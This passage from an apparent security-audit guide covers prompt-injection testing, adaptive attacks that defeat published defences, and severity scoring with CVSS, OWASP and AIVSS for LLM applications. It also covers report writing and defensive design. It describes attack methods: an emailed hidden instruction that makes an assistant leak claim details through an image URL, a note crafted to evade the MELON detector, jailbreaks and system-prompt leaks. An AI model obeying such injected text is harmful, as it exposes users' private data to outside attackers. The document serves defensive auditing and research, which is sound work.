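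The thesis reports that attacks fully or possibly succeeded for 39.8% of the prompts against A, 13.6% against B and 20.1% against C. These percentages are out of all 279 prompts, but 82 of those did not apply to A or B. Excluding those 82, the rates are about 56% for A and 19% for B, so the longer system prompt still cut the rate by about two thirds. The rate for C could be anywhere from 22% to 57%, because one table implies that 249 prompts applied but another lists verdicts for only 99.

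Human reviewers agreed with the judging model on 94.5% of 91 sampled answers. The thesis says that the judge never confused success with failure, but its table records two "successes" that a person downgraded to failures. Applied to all the verdicts, two errors among 45 sampled successes imply that the judge wrongly flagged about 3% of failed attacks as successes. That error rate hardly matters for configuration A, where more than half the prompts worked, but if only 1% of attacks worked, most of the judge's flags would be wrong. High agreement in one setting therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy on a better-defended system.

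The pipeline also includes a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most promising prompts and has a model rewrite them. It reached its "breakthrough" score against all three configurations within five rounds. Jannawar presents this as evidence that evolved attacks can defeat systems that withstand the whole library. But none of the three configurations had withstood the whole library, each was tested in only one run, and the score was based on matching words and patterns in the replies, not on confirmed leaks. Larger studies provide better evidence for adaptive attacks.

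### What happens when the attacker adapts

A fixed attack was written before the defence it is supposed to test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could study each defence and adjust. The attackers repeatedly proposed prompts, scored the results, kept the best and updated their method. Attack success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although the rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

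| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so the model can tell trusted from untrusted | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known injections | 2% | 96% |

Another defence, MELON, runs the model twice. The second time, it replaces the user's request with an instruction to summarise the tool results. If the model makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from an injection. An automated attack tailored to this design added a note saying that any system only summarising the text should ignore the injected instructions. The attack then worked 95% of the time.

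Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how much effort it would take, so they allowed a lot of computing power. Some of their attackers also saw a detector's confidence score after every attempt. A stranger emailing the insurer would learn much less, perhaps only whether an image request had arrived. These success rates are therefore too high to use as estimates for the claims mailbox, but they are a good reason to distrust a vendor who quotes only results from a fixed test.

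Models have improved a great deal since then. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that two earlier attacking models, trained by trial and error, found no successful attacks against leading models. That could mean the targets had become safe or the attackers were too weak. In November, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) provided evidence that the attackers were too weak. The team at Google DeepMind had 16 AI agents attack together, sharing notes and copying from the best attempts. The goal in each of 100 scenarios was to make the target call a tool unrelated to the user's request. The table shows the results with Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker.

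| Target | Scenarios broken within 150 tries | Within 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97 | 99 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 | 99 |
| GLM-5.3 | 99 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99 | 99 |

Three weaker Gemini models found almost no successful attacks on Gemini 4 Argon in 150 tries. An auditor who used one of them would have reported a nearly perfect result. According to Kurakin and colleagues, the stronger attacker was better at making the unwanted tool call look like a required step in the user's task.

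The results for Gemini 4 Argon also suggest that the attempts were not independent. If each scenario had a fixed chance of breaking on every try, 13 scenarios broken after 150 tries would imply at most about 28 after 320, but the agents broke 34. With only 100 scenarios, chance may explain some of the difference, but we would expect such a difference if the attackers were learning.

The researchers switched off the Gemini models' outside defences and tested harmless tool calls, which a model may be more willing to make. In a separate test with the defences on and harmful goals, a different attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in six of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. An insurer can therefore make attacks much harder by choosing its model carefully, but it should not assume that they will all fail.

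### Fixed suites and expert testers

A fixed suite of attacks is still useful because the insurer can run it before and after changing a model or a prompt. The suite has to be large, since testers need about 435 attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 10% to 5%. They should also withhold some of the attacks from the developers, who might otherwise block the exact wording without fixing the weakness. CAISI took a similar precaution when it built new attacks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, testing them on tasks it had not used to develop them. The new attacks succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing attack.

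People can find attacks that a suite lacks. On a subset of the scenarios in *The Attacker Moves Second*, human participants collectively succeeded in every scenario, while automated search succeeded in 69%. The humans were taking part in a competition with more than 500 participants, so their result doesn't indicate what two consultants would find in ten days. Jannawar also compared the thesis's tool with manual testing of configuration B, but the results chapter describes the outcomes only as expectations.

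The human advantage may be shrinking. Fewer than 1% of the attacks saved from the Gray Swan competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, and Kurakin and colleagues suggest that human red-teaming may have found nearly all it can. But the saved attacks are a fixed suite, so their failure on a new model does not show that the same people would fail if they could write new attacks.

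Experienced testers also notice flaws that prompt generators don't test for, such as the missing permission check in NVISO's chatbot. The insurer's two testers could run the automated attacks overnight on the staging copy and spend their days reading code, checking flagged answers and inventing new emails. When a new email works, they should repeat it unchanged at least 50 times to estimate its success rate, then add it to the suite. The rate will help them judge likelihood when they rate the finding's severity.

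## Rating the severity of findings

Suppose the insurer's testers finish with a dozen findings, including one that a hostile email can cause claim details to leak after 3% of the handlers' questions. The insurer can't fix everything at once, so the testers give each finding a severity rating. They can judge impact and likelihood in words, or calculate a score from 0 to 10.

### Impact and likelihood

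Impact is the harm a successful attack would do, and likelihood is the chance that one will happen. The assessor rates each as low, medium or high and looks up the pair in a table. The OWASP Risk Rating Methodology uses this one:

| | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High impact** | Medium | High | Critical |
| **Medium impact** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Low impact** | Note | Low | Medium |

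OWASP divides likelihood into eight factors, including the attackers' skill and motive, how easily they could find and exploit the weakness, and whether anyone would notice. The assessor scores each factor from 0 to 9 and takes the average. Technical impact has four factors: loss of confidentiality, integrity, availability and accountability (the ability to trace an action to a person). OWASP also has factors for business impact, which Moia and colleagues left out of their survey because they differ between companies. That reason doesn't apply to an auditor working for one company.

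The impact of the insurer's finding is high because the leaked details could come from a stranger's medical report, and the insurer cannot get them back once they reach an outside server. One answer would expose only a few claims, but the same email can work again.

Likelihood is harder to judge. If someone sends the email, a leak is almost certain, because a 3% chance per question gives a 95% chance of at least one leak in 100 questions. The sender needs no account and little skill. But it is unclear how many people will try. Attackers already hide instructions in email, as in the phishing campaign Barracuda reported, but Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers through EchoLeak. Rating likelihood as Medium is a reasonable compromise and makes the finding High overall.

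| Change | Impact | Likelihood | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | High | Medium | High |
| Criminals start using this attack against insurers | High | High | Critical |
| Only wiki editors can plant the text | High | Low | Medium |
| A new model ignores every test email, but the page still loads outside images | High | Low | Medium |
| The platform searches only the claim that the handler has open | Low | Medium | Low |

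Blocking outside images would close this path. A misstated policy would be a separate finding with its own rating.

The table's highest impact level is High. If the insurer let the assistant approve payments, a hostile email could do far more damage, but the rating would stay the same because the impact is already High. The testers would have to explain the difference in words.

### What CVSS 4.0 measures

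The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) replaces these broad judgements with more specific ones. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains it. The assessor chooses a value for each of 11 inputs, and a fixed procedure converts those values into a base score. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 to 10 Critical.

| Input | Possible values | What the assessor decides |
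|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network, adjacent, local, physical | Where the attacker must be |
| Attack complexity | Low, high | Whether the attacker must get past a protection |
| Attack requirements | None, present | Whether success depends on particular conditions at the target |
| Privileges required | None, low, high | What access the attacker needs beforehand |
| User interaction | None, passive, active | What another person must do |
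| Harm to the vulnerable system (three inputs) | None, low, high | Loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability |
| Harm to subsequent systems (three inputs) | None, low, high | The same losses elsewhere |

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* defines the vulnerable system as the one with the flaw. Subsequent systems are anything else harmed when someone exploits it, which can include human safety. Obsidian Security's attack on LiteLLM affected both the gateway, which was the vulnerable system, and the developer's computer that ran the attackers' command, which was a subsequent system. Version 3 had a single input, called Scope, for whether harm spread beyond the flawed component. According to Tenable's *CVSSv4 is coming*, users found Scope confusing and hard to measure, so version 4.0 dropped it and rates harm to the vulnerable and subsequent systems separately.

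The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns that the base score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. The score ignores whether attackers are using the flaw and how the affected organisation has set up its systems. Assessors can add threat and environmental inputs to cover these, which changes the label from CVSS-B (base) to CVSS-BT, CVSS-BE or CVSS-BTE. The CVSS special interest group's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends adding both, because a base score describes the worst case on an unspecified system. That suits a flaw in a product with thousands of customers, but the insurer's assistant is a single deployment that its testers have just studied for ten days, so they have little reason to stop at the base score.

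### Inputs that are hard to set for prompt injection

CVSS has no input for how often an attack works. Rapid7 (2023) describes the attack complexity input as a consideration of mitigating controls, and the sender of a hostile email does no extra work when the model ignores it. A low complexity rating therefore suits the insurer's assistant even if the attack succeeds only 3% of the time, unless the email has to get past an injection filter.

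Attack requirements are more debatable. The attack works only if a handler asks a question that retrieves the email, which could count as a condition at the target. But the EchoLeak researchers largely removed that condition by giving one email headings on many topics.

User interaction should be rated "passive" for the insurer, since the handler asks an ordinary question and doesn't know anything is wrong. Tenable explains that interaction is active when the targeted user does something intentionally, such as disabling a security feature. Even specialists get this input wrong. OWASP chose "active" for an example in which an attacker gradually manipulates an online assistant, because the attacker has to hold a dialogue with it. The attacker is not the targeted user, so "none" would be better, and the example's CVSS score of 2.1 is probably too low.

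The boundary of the vulnerable system is also uncertain. The flaw is in the chat page and the prompt, the data come from the document store, and the handler's browser sends them out. If the testers treat all this as one system, the main harm is a high loss of confidentiality in the vulnerable system. If they treat the document store as separate, they record the same loss under a subsequent system. Either choice is defensible, as long as they don't count the loss twice. The same problem arises with conventional software. In a forum discussion titled *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*, a contributor to the wiki software XWiki pointed out that access to the host server might or might not cross a boundary, because some XWiki users already have that access.

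These choices can change a score considerably. The effect of one input is hard to see in version 4.0, which takes its scores from a table of grouped combinations, but version 3.1 has an explicit formula. The table below applies that formula to the insurer's finding, assuming an attack over the network without an account and a high loss of confidentiality only.

| Complexity | User interaction | Scope | CVSS 3.1 score |
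|---|---|---|---|
| High | Required | Unchanged | 5.3 (Medium) |
| Low | Required | Unchanged | 6.5 (Medium) |
| Low | Required | Changed | 7.4 (High) |
| Low | None | Unchanged | 7.5 (High) |
| Low | None | Changed | 8.6 (High) |

The second and third rows are the easiest to defend, and they fall on opposite sides of the line between Medium and High. Scores for EchoLeak also fell into different bands, with Microsoft rating it Critical and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rating it High.

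### The AIVSS formula

CVSS also has no input for what an AI agent can do by itself. In OWASP's example, an SQL injection flaw in a tool that only displays reports lets an attacker read the database. An autonomous agent with the same flaw might read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. OWASP's draft Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) raises the CVSS score to account for this autonomy. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March.

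The assessor starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 point for each of ten factors:

- autonomy
- access to tools
- control through natural language
- use of context
- unpredictability
- opacity
- lasting memory
- changing identity
- interaction with other agents
- the ability to modify itself

The rest is arithmetic:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

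score = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent protections, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones.

One of OWASP's examples is a message to a customer-service agent that causes errors in other agents behind it. The CVSS score is 7.1, the factor sum is 8, and a demonstration exists:

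uplift = (10 − 7.1) × 0.8 × 0.97 = 2.25

The total is 9.35, which OWASP rounds to 9.4, a Critical score. Partial mitigation would reduce it to 7.8 (High), and strong mitigation to 6.3 (Medium).

### Testing the formula

With a factor sum of 8 and a multiplier of 0.97, the formula simplifies to:

score = (7.76 + 0.224 × CVSS) × mitigation factor

An unmitigated finding therefore starts at 7.8 before the assessor considers the flaw, and each CVSS point adds less than a quarter of a point to the score.

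| CVSS score | No or weak mitigation | Partial | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| 2.1 | 8.2 | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| 5.4 | 9.0 | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| 7.1 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| 10.0 | 10.0 | 8.3 | 6.7 |

Every unmitigated flaw in such an agent is rated at least High, however trivial, and a CVSS score of 5.4 is enough for Critical. With strong mitigation, every finding is rated Medium. The rating usually depends more on the choice of mitigation factor than on the flaw, so a client who disliked a rating would do best to argue that its protections were strong.

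The CVSS score, which OWASP calls the "baseline risk floor", is a floor only for unmitigated findings. With strong mitigation, no finding can score above 6.7, whatever its factors, so even a flaw with a CVSS score of 10 would be rated Medium. An assessor could also count the same protection twice, by choosing high attack complexity in CVSS and then lowering the mitigation factor.

OWASP's ten worked examples, all unmitigated, span fewer severity levels under AIVSS than under CVSS. Under CVSS, three are Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. Under AIVSS, seven are Critical and three High. A company with those ten findings would find it harder to decide which to fix first from the AIVSS ratings.

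The project has reasons for its pessimistic settings. A working demonstration counts almost as much as a real attack because anyone can reuse a prompt written in plain language, and attackers can have AI agents turn a description of a flaw into an exploit. The default is no mitigation because protections for agents are often incomplete or untested. Strong protections can remove only a third of the score because, in OWASP's judgement, no protection can anticipate everything an unpredictable agent might do. These reasons justify doubting a client's untested defences, but they do not explain why the multiplier for strong protections should be 0.67. OWASP calls that value provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report their results.

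It also warns that the scores are ordinal, so they give an order but the distances between them have no fixed meaning, and that users should therefore not average them and should treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent, since both are Critical. This advice is sound, but it fits poorly with a formula that adds ten ordinal ratings and multiplies the result.

Where the uplift is large, OWASP recommends restricting the agent rather than focusing on the flaw, because a patch alone would barely change the score. This is sensible for prompt injection, which nobody can fully patch, but it can mislead for ordinary flaws. In the example, reducing the CVSS score from 7.1 to 2.1 lowers the overall score only from 9.4 to 8.2, yet a complete repair would remove the finding.

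The factors strongly affect the score for the insurer's assistant. The assistant uses natural language only to answer questions (0.5), varies its answers (1), explains its reasoning poorly (0.5) and has a permanent document store (1), for a sum of 3. If its finding had a CVSS score of 7.1, the unmitigated AIVSS score would be 7.9, or High. OWASP's own example of a poisoned document store has a sum of 7.5, which includes a full point for self-modification because, by OWASP's reasoning, retrieval changes the agent's knowledge. With that sum, the insurer's finding would score 9.2, or Critical. OWASP designed AIVSS for agents that act, so the testers can reasonably leave it out until the assistant does more than answer questions.

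### How much scoring systems disagree

Moia and colleagues rated the same threats to LLM systems with CVSS 3.1 and the OWASP Risk Rating. The two methods gave the same label to 29 of 52 threats, while OWASP's label was higher for 17 and lower for six. One confidentiality threat that uses indirect prompts was rated Medium (5.8) under CVSS and Critical under OWASP. The same researchers applied both methods to the same scenarios, so differences between raters cannot explain the gap. Part of the gap comes from different inputs, since OWASP's method includes the attacker's motive and CVSS includes user interaction.

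The boundaries between labels also affect severity ratings. One threat had a likelihood of 5.8 and an impact of 5.8, both just under the 6 needed for High, and was rated Medium. Another had a likelihood of 6.5 and an impact of only 3.8, and was rated High. Testers should recheck any rating that depends on a few tenths of a point.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, applied four scoring systems to 56 attacks on language models and found that the scores varied too little to separate the dangerous attacks from the rest. Three language models assigned the values, which the researchers averaged and then reviewed. Averaging tends to reduce differences, but the eight prompt injections in the study still had CVSS scores from 5.9 to 9.3.

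In a newer comparison, *SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) rates "skills", packages of instructions and code that people add to AI agents, using both CVSS 4.0 and its own score. The new score combines five ratings: how easily text can redirect the skill, how sensitive its data are, whether its actions can be undone, how far harm could spread, and how much the skill would add to an attack that combines several. In a labelled collection of 100 skills, those that exposed data averaged 1.8 under CVSS, while their averages on the five ratings imply about 5.1 on the new scale. The researchers explain that CVSS has no input for harm that comes from written instructions.

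The pattern was different in a larger set of 1,299 evaluations from a public marketplace, so neither system is consistently stricter. CVSS rated 164 skills High or Critical, while the new score rated only 48 that high because it requires a skill to be dangerous in several ways at once. A language model chose all the values, and the average of the new score on the labelled collection ranged from 1.7 to 5.6 depending on the model.

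### How much assessors disagree

People disagree about CVSS too. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), 85% of the evaluators surveyed considered the system inconsistent, though 80% still found it useful. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 68% of participants changed their ratings when they reassessed the same flaws.

Jafarikhah and colleagues had six language models choose CVSS 3.1 values for more than 31,000 published flaws, based only on the flaws' descriptions. GPT-5 did best overall. It matched the published user interaction value for 89% of flaws, compared with 63% for always choosing the most common value. For attack complexity, it matched 84.7%, less than a percentage point better than always answering "low". The descriptions often lacked the necessary context, which suggests that a larger model would not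 help much unless someone supplied the missing facts.

An auditor's draft finding contains more context, but it can introduce a different error by leading a model to overrate severity. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, tested eight models on 240 full reports from Huntr, a platform that pays people for finding flaws in AI software. Each report had a CVSS rating agreed between the vendor and the finder. The best combination of model and prompt gave the right severity level for 49.6% of the reports, while always answering "Medium" would have scored 39.2%. With every prompt, the models overrated at least 45% of the reports. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 Low findings.

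Feng and colleagues examined four reports closely and traced the errors to three patterns. The models treated harm described as possible as if it had happened. They took severe damage as a sign that an attack had crossed a security boundary. Where information was missing, they assumed the worst case.

The eight models are now old, but a smaller test with Claude Opus 5.5 suggests that the first habit persists. One report described a website that let users change their email address without entering a password. Opus scored it 6.1, reasoning that the flaw could lead to account takeover, which the report never claimed. After the researchers separated the finder's observations from the finder's claims, Opus scored it 4.2. The published scores also differed, at 8.1 on Huntr and 3.5 in the NVD. Those two sources disagreed on three of the four reports, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible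 ratings.

The study also has a practical lesson for human auditors, who want their findings to look important too. They should rate a flaw by what an attacker could do immediately after exploiting it. In the insurer's tests, only a marker from an invented claim reached the testers' server, but the same email could obtain real medical details in production. The rating should reflect the possible exposure of those details, without assuming that the attacker then blackmails the customer.

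Disagreement does less harm if readers can see where it comes from. If a report lists every CVSS value with a reason, the insurer can change one value and recalculate. The CVE Program recommends recording the configurations and access that an attack depends on. It also suggests adding a Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) analysis, which uses a decision tree to help an organisation decide how urgently to act. OWASP is developing a version of SSVC that covers AI agents, for use alongside its own scores.

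### Jailbreaks with no further effect

Suppose a claims handler persuades the assistant to ignore its instructions and write an insulting limerick. Moia and colleagues scored many jailbreaks 7.6 (High) on CVSS, assuming that the attacker gains complete control of the model and access to some sensitive data. Mansour Bahar and Wazan consider CVSS a poor fit for jailbreaks because the attacker changes the model's output and may cause no data breach or outage. Microsoft (2023) counts an injected instruction as a vulnerability if it makes the model perform a completely different task, which, read literally, would include writing the limerick.

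The severity of an attack on a deployed application should depend on whether it lets someone do something they could not do before. A user who jailbreaks an assistant into writing insulting limericks could already have written them unaided. If the assistant reveals no restricted data and takes no action, auditors should note the jailbreak in the report without giving it a severity rating.

The same jailbreak can be serious elsewhere. With NVISO's test chatbot, it could expose company documents. The missing permission check is the finding there, and it deserves a high rating even if the jailbreak rarely works. A chatbot on a public website is another exception, because its answers appear under the company's name and a customer can publish them. A Low or Medium rating would usually be enough for that case, depending on what the chatbot can be made to say. Model providers may also suspend an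 account that produces forbidden content, which would matter to the insurer if its whole claims department depended on that account.

### Leaked system prompts

Hidden context exposure is an entry in the OWASP LLM Top 10, but that list ranks categories of risk, so testers still have to judge the particular system prompt. If the prompt contains only instructions about tone and layout, leaking it does little harm. Knowing the exact wording might help someone write a better injection, but developers should assume that determined users will obtain it anyway. Testers can mention the leak so that nobody later puts a secret in the prompt.

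If the prompt contains a database password, the testers should report the password as the finding and rate its severity by what it gives access to. The insurer should replace the password whether or not the testers extracted it. If the prompt tells the model not to show injury files to household handlers, the testers should check whether any software enforces that rule. If none does, they should report the missing control and rate it by the files it exposes.

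Some prompts contain information that is valuable in itself. The insurer's prompt might tell the assistant to recommend settling claims of up to €2,000 without an inspection. Handlers are supposed to know that limit, so a handler who extracts it gains nothing. But a hostile email could make the assistant leak the limit through an image address to a customer, who could then claim €1,950 to avoid an inspection.

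## Writing findings, remediation advice and the retest

After rating the findings, the insurer's testers have to describe them to people who did not see the tests. Directors will decide what to pay for, developers will have to repeat each attack, and somebody will check the fixes a month later. *Reporting and Communication*, a practitioner handbook from cph-sec, treats executives and engineers as audiences that need different explanations of the same problem.

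### The parts of a report

Redfox Cybersecurity's *How to write a pentest report for an AI application with template* puts scope and method before the executive summary and ends with an appendix of raw attack text and tool output. Other firms use a different order, but the insurer should expect these parts:

| Part | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|
| Executive summary | What an attacker could obtain or change, and what to do first |
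| Scope and limits | What the testers examined, what they left out, and at whose request |
| Method | Dates, accounts, model versions and settings |
| Coverage table | Every threat the testers considered, including those that produced no finding |
| Findings table | One row for each weakness |
| Detailed findings | Evidence, cause and advice |
| Retest results | What changed, and what happened when the testers tried again |

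Redfox Cybersecurity's template for the executive summary counts the findings at each severity level before describing the worst one. A director at the insurer would learn more from this:

> A stranger who emails the claims address can obtain details of customers' claims. In tests with invented claims, this happened after six of 200 ordinary questions. The insurer can close this route by changing the chat page, a change its developers expect to take two days.

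The coverage table prevents a different misunderstanding. "No findings" can mean that the testers looked hard and found nothing, or that they hardly looked. The insurer's table could separate the two like this:

| Threat | Work done | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile email reveals claim details | One email, 200 questions; scripted answers on the chat page | Finding 1 |
| A handler reads a restricted claim | Two accounts and two letters, before and after permission changes | No failure seen |
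| The cache ignores permissions | None; the staging cache stopped working on day nine | Not tested |
| A provider keeps data too long | Read both contracts and account settings | Documents only |

### The columns of the findings table

| Column | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A number that never changes, so that tickets and retests refer to the same weakness |
| Title | Who can do what to whom |
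| Component | The part that has to change, which may not be the model |
| Category | An entry from a published list such as the OWASP LLM Top 10, with the edition |
| Severity | The rating, with its reasons in the detailed entry |
| Ease of exploitation | The access, skill and luck an attacker needs |
| Status | Open, partly fixed, fixed or accepted, with a date |
| Owner | The person who has to fix the weakness or accept the risk |

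Ease of exploitation should have its own column because a severity rating can hide it. Two findings may both be rated High, one because anyone can exploit it and the other because a rare attack would do severe damage. Findings that cite an OWASP category should also give the edition, because OWASP renumbers its categories. "LLM10" meant unbounded consumption in 2025 and means improper output handling in 2026.

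### The evidence an AI finding needs

For an ordinary web flaw, developers can usually work from the request, the response and the steps to reproduce it. A flaw that involves a model may not reappear on the next attempt, so developers also need the test conditions and the number of attempts and successes. cph-sec calls a report "scientifically incomplete" if it leaves out sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. It also recommends including the exact input, because a prompt that works in one interface may fail in another.

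If the assistant names a customer, the report should show the document that the name came from, as evidence that the model didn't invent it. Testers can also ask the same questions with a harmless email in the store instead of the hostile one. If nothing leaks, the hostile text probably caused the original leak.

### Three reports compared

Clients rarely publish their audits. Alpha-Omega, which supports security work on open-source software, published a summary of its audits of AI projects but did not say which project each finding came from. Three fuller examples are available.

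The first report, Abacus Group's *Large Language Model and Generative AI Penetration Testing Report* (2024), is real, with the client's name removed. It covers a retrieval platform that answered questions about customer call transcripts. The second, Tagwercher Web Application Security's *Atlas AI, LLM Security Review* (2026), describes attacks on a fictitious sales assistant. The firm uses this report to attract clients, and it shows what the firm promises to deliver. The third is Trail of Bits' audit of Ask Astro.

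| | Abacus Group | Tagwercher | Trail of Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Real, name removed | Fictitious | Real and named |
| Access | One user account | Two user accounts, no code | Source code |
| Findings | 4 Moderate, 4 Low | 3 Critical, 2 High | 1 High, 1 Medium, 2 Low |
| Strength | Marks each finding "exploited" or only "detected" | States limits, deadlines and retest terms | Traces faults to particular code or design choices |

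Only two of Abacus Group's eight findings concern the model or its data. The more serious is a leak of personal details that the client's software was supposed to remove from transcripts. The software missed numbers that the speech recognition had written as words. The testers obtained a customer's full name, address, date of birth and part of a Social Security number from one transcript. They confirmed the leak in the source documents, which is better evidence than the model's answer alone.

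The ratings are less helpful. Abacus Group combines impact with ease of exploitation and reserves High for findings that rate High on both. It rated the leak of the customer's identity details Moderate, the same as an outdated encryption setting, a missing browser policy, and a chatbot that could be tricked into explaining how to make chlorine gas. A client with time to fix only one of the four could not use the ratings to choose. The chlorine gas instructions reveal none of the client's data, so that finding should rank well below the leak.

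The report also doesn't mention testing instructions spoken by a caller. Customers supply half of every transcript, so a caller could dictate text for the model to read later. This is the spoken equivalent of an email to the insurer's claims mailbox. An attacker might then have exploited the missing browser policy, since such a policy can restrict where a page loads images from. Abacus Group lists the missing policy as an ordinary web fault and does not report whether the model's answers could make the page load an image. It warns, however, that several low-risk faults may combine into a serious one.

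Tagwercher's sample has a finding almost identical to the insurer's. A hidden instruction in a PDF makes the assistant write an image address containing the user's recent conversation, and the browser sends it out. The description is clear enough for a developer to repeat the attack. But the parts of the report disagree with each other:

- The severity table gives clients seven days to fix a Critical finding. The action plan allows 30 days for the PDF attack, which has the highest score in the report (9.6).
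- The coverage table reports nothing serious under improper output handling, although the findings table puts the PDF attack in that category.
- The leaked system prompt scores 9.1, yet its description concedes that the leak "is not, on its own, an exploit".
- The title of the last finding says an attacker can multiply costs by 60 to 120. The report's own figures, about 240,000 tokens a minute against a normal 200, imply a factor of about 1,200.

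A second person could have caught all four by comparing the tables and redoing one division. The firm also reports findings rated below High only by telephone, so the client has no written record of weaknesses that might later combine. Neither sample names an owner for any finding.

### The insurer's finding

A hurried tester might write the insurer's main finding like this:

> The AI assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection, which an attacker could use to make it reveal sensitive information. We recommend strengthening the system prompt and adding guardrails.

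All of this may be true, but it would probably lead to the wrong fix. A developer could add a warning to the system prompt, try the email once, see the attack fail and close the ticket. If the attack succeeds after 3% of questions, that single check would pass 97% of the time even if the new prompt had no effect.

Here is a more useful row for the findings table, with invented details:

| ID | Title | Component | Category | Severity | Ease | Status | Owner |
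|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A stranger's email can send customers' claim details to an outside server | Chat page; document search | Prompt injection; improper output handling (OWASP 2026) | High | High: one email, no account | Open, 16 October 2026 | Clara Vogel, claims software |

The detailed entry would read:

> The testers used a staging copy with invented claims from 5 to 16 October 2026. It ran the first provider's model (version of 1 September) at temperature 0.7, with system prompt 14, ten passages per search, and model fallback and the answer cache off. To reproduce the finding, a tester sends email A-07 from the appendix to the claims address, waits for the import, signs in as the household handler and asks the 200 questions in the appendix, each in a new conversation. The search retrieved the email for 60 questions. In six of those cases, the model wrote an image address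 containing details of another customer's claim, the browser requested the image, and the testers' server received the claim's marker. The leak rate was 3% of questions (95% confidence interval, about 1% to 6%). With a harmless email in place of A-07, none of the 200 questions caused a leak. The testers also gave the page ten scripted answers with outside image addresses, and the browser requested all ten images. The leak occurs because the chat page loads images from any server and the search can put several customers' documents in one prompt. The severity is high because the prompt could include medical reports in production and the sender needs no account, although nobody knows how many people will try. The insurer should load images only from its own server and show outside links as plain text, then limit each search to the open claim and the wiki. The system should also alert the security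 team when an answer contains an outside address. The finding is fixed when no answer, scripted or real, can make the browser contact an outside server from any page that displays answers.

The 3% describes only one email and one model version, while the direct test tells the developers where to start.

### Putting the advice in order

Advice should begin with changes that work even when the model obeys the attacker.

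| Step | At the insurer | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Break the path by design | Block outside images and links on the chat page | The model may still obey the email and give a false answer |
| Reduce privileges | Search only the open claim and the wiki | The email can still affect answers about its own claim |
| Add filters and monitoring | Flag hidden text in emails; alert on outside addresses in answers | A reworded email may get through |
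| Assign the residual risk | A named manager accepts what remains or withdraws the feature | Whatever the manager has accepted |

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends a similar order: secure design, then techniques that make injection harder, then monitoring. For the second step, he cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model reads text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's level. For example, if a customer may see only their own claim, an assistant that has read the customer's email should see only that claim.

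Monitoring comes later in the order but can give early warning of an attack. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine an attack, and failed attempts leave traces, which at the insurer would include a blocked image request. He suggests logging enough to recognise suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output. These records would need the same short retention and restricted access as the gateway's prompt log.

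The sample reports put weaker measures first. Tagwercher's first remedy for the PDF attack is to mark the document's text more clearly in the prompt, and the browser policy that would block the image comes third. Abacus Group suggests a stricter system prompt, a second model to check answers, or "pruning" the model's unneeded knowledge. The client probably could not prune the model, which the report describes elsewhere as remotely hosted. The firm advises the client to try every change in a test environment first, because it does not know the application well enough to promise that the advice will work.

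### Designs that separate untrusted text from actions

Blocking images suits an assistant that only writes answers, but an agent that sends email or approves payments needs a more thorough design. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose that once such an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six patterns that follow from this principle.

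| Pattern | How it works | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | It cannot handle requests the developers did not foresee |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside data | The data can still change what an email says |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | A document can still lie about itself |
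| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another reads untrusted text and has no tools | The second model's text may still be false |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | As for plan then execute |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The reply cannot take account of how the user put the question |

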